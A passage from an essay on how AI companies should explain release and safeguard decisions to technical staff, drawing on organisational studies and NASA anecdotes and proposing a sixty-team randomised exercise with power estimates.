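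The findings come from seven interviews at one hospitality company, so they don't show how common such reactions are and may not apply to research organisations. In those interviews, though, a reason without detail led to the same kind of guessing as no reason. The explanation *Heron stays offline because of the current situation* would probably lead to guessing too, and staff wouldn't know when to ask whether the situation had changed.

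*The consequences of face-threatening feedback on innovators' psychological safety* (2023) examines how the tactfulness of termination messages affects innovators. Very few studies look at how managers communicate such decisions, according to the paper. The study varied how tactful the messages were but did not vary the reasons.

How often projects end may also matter. *Moving forward from project failure* (2014) reports that failure upsets people less when they think their organisation treats it as normal. Explanations may therefore do less to reduce distress in a laboratory that often cancels projects, which would make the finding about acceptance weaker there. Staff will still need the information just as much, and a manager can easily mistake their calm for understanding.

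### Secrecy and direct access to leaders

When secrecy means that staff get only part of the reason, the finding about guessing applies more strongly and explanations have less effect. Managers usually know the reason first, but secrecy can reverse this. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies limit access to their most advanced internal systems according to need and perhaps security clearance, and share test results and safety measures with "cleared internal staff". If a company grants clearance by task, the engineer who runs a safeguard may have it when her manager doesn't. She then knows the reason, and he has to take her word for it. Clearing both of them would avoid this.

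Some AI companies may be informal enough for an engineer to write directly to the chief executive. The finding that intent gets lost between levels would apply less to them, since fewer people retell the reason. But direct access helps only if staff use it. The day after the cancellation, a colleague in NASA's Mission Operations offered to pursue Rocha's request through her own channels. He declined because he thought the programme's managers had made up their minds and would change them only for definitive data.

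Informal access can also cause confusion about who has asked for what. Two shuttle managers had contacted the military on their own initiative, so when Ham looked for an official request, she found none. At a company where anyone can message anyone, three people might ask for the same test in three ways, and if one is refused, the other two might hear that the test has been ruled out altogether. Whoever turns down a request should therefore take a few minutes to write down which request it was, why they refused it, and what would change their mind.

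### Staff who can resign, speak out or hold shares

Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job, which probably strengthens the case for explaining decisions to them. *Thank you for the bad news* reports an experiment, a survey of 1,795 employees during a major restructuring, and a study that surveyed 174 workers five times during layoffs and wage cuts. In all three, poorer communication from the organisation was associated with a stronger intention to leave among employees who identified strongly with it, because these employees had become more cynical. People who joined an AI company for its stated mission may well identify strongly with it too. The researchers measured intentions to leave, and many people who think about leaving stay, but Greenberg counted actual resignations and the results were consistent with this finding.

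Staff who leave can also contradict the company in public. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two years later the company put its safety teams under a research leader (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the change was meant to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product, and both views may be right.

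Employees at an AI company could read a memo explaining a release decision and press criticism of that explanation within days of each other. Factory workers rarely see their company's reasons disputed in the press, so a one-sided explanation will probably fail sooner at an AI company. Executives who fear publicity may give fewer reasons, and dismissals like those at OpenAI may discourage staff from asking for them.

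Employees who own shares in their company may gain from a successful release and lose from a delay, so a delay is bad news for them. Since explanations help most after bad outcomes, a company with many shareholding staff may need to explain its delays more carefully than its releases, while staff who are worried about the risks need more careful explanations of releases. None of the studies described here measured this. It will matter more if AI companies list on the stock market, as OpenAI has confidentially filed to do.

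### A study with sixty teams

None of the research described so far tested whether technical staff at an AI company knew the reasons for a release, or whether knowing them changed what they did. METR's interviews and Anthropic's staff survey were about how much AI speeds up research. The employees who spoke to Axios were anonymous and chose to come forward. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies deploy AI internally, so outsiders can't fully describe even the setting these staff work in. The companies may have surveyed their own staff on the question without publishing the results.

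A larger and stricter version of the forty-team training exercise could fill much of the gap. It would need sixty teams, each with a manager and four engineers. One large company could supply them, or an outside evaluator could recruit them from several. Random assignment within each company would split the sixty teams into two groups of thirty.

All sixty managers would receive the same release decision and the same exact conditions. Thirty would also get the full decision record and half an hour to question someone playing the decision-maker. The other thirty would spend that half-hour on the product's technical details, so that both groups get equal attention. This is a stricter test of the value of giving reasons than a comparison with a bare instruction. It is also more useful, because a careful company will pass on the conditions anyway and needs to know what the reasons add.

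In the afternoon, each manager would brief their team, which would then face six situations that the conditions don't cover. In three, the safeguard would stop protecting customers unless the team acted. In the other three, a change would look alarming but do no harm. Including the harmless situations would prevent a team from getting full marks by refusing everything.

The measure would be the share of the six situations that a team handles correctly. Outside judges who don't know which group a team belongs to would compare its actions with answers the organisers had fixed in advance. Where possible, those answers should come from a calculation, to avoid treating an executive's opinion as the truth. For a filter like Heron's, the judges could check whether an attacker's chance of success stays within two in nine. They wouldn't score the teams' stated reasons, because teams that had received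 the reasons could win by repeating them.

Suppose teams without the reasons handle half the situations correctly, roughly as Shattuck's officers did, and teams given the reasons handle 70 per cent. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, a study with sixty teams would detect the difference about four times in five, and one with forty teams about two times in three. If the reasons add only 10 points, even a study with sixty teams would miss the effect about seven times in ten. A null result would therefore count against a large benefit but would not rule out a small one.

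The exercise would take about 1,200 hours of staff time if each of the 300 people spent half a day on it. It couldn't show whether explanations keep people from resigning, since nobody's job or shares would depend on an invented product. It also couldn't show what people remember three months later unless the organisers retested some of the teams. Teams that volunteer may have managers who already explain things well, so a company should choose the teams itself. If the two groups scored about the same, the company could concentrate on writing exact conditions and give the longer briefings only for its most hazardous releases.
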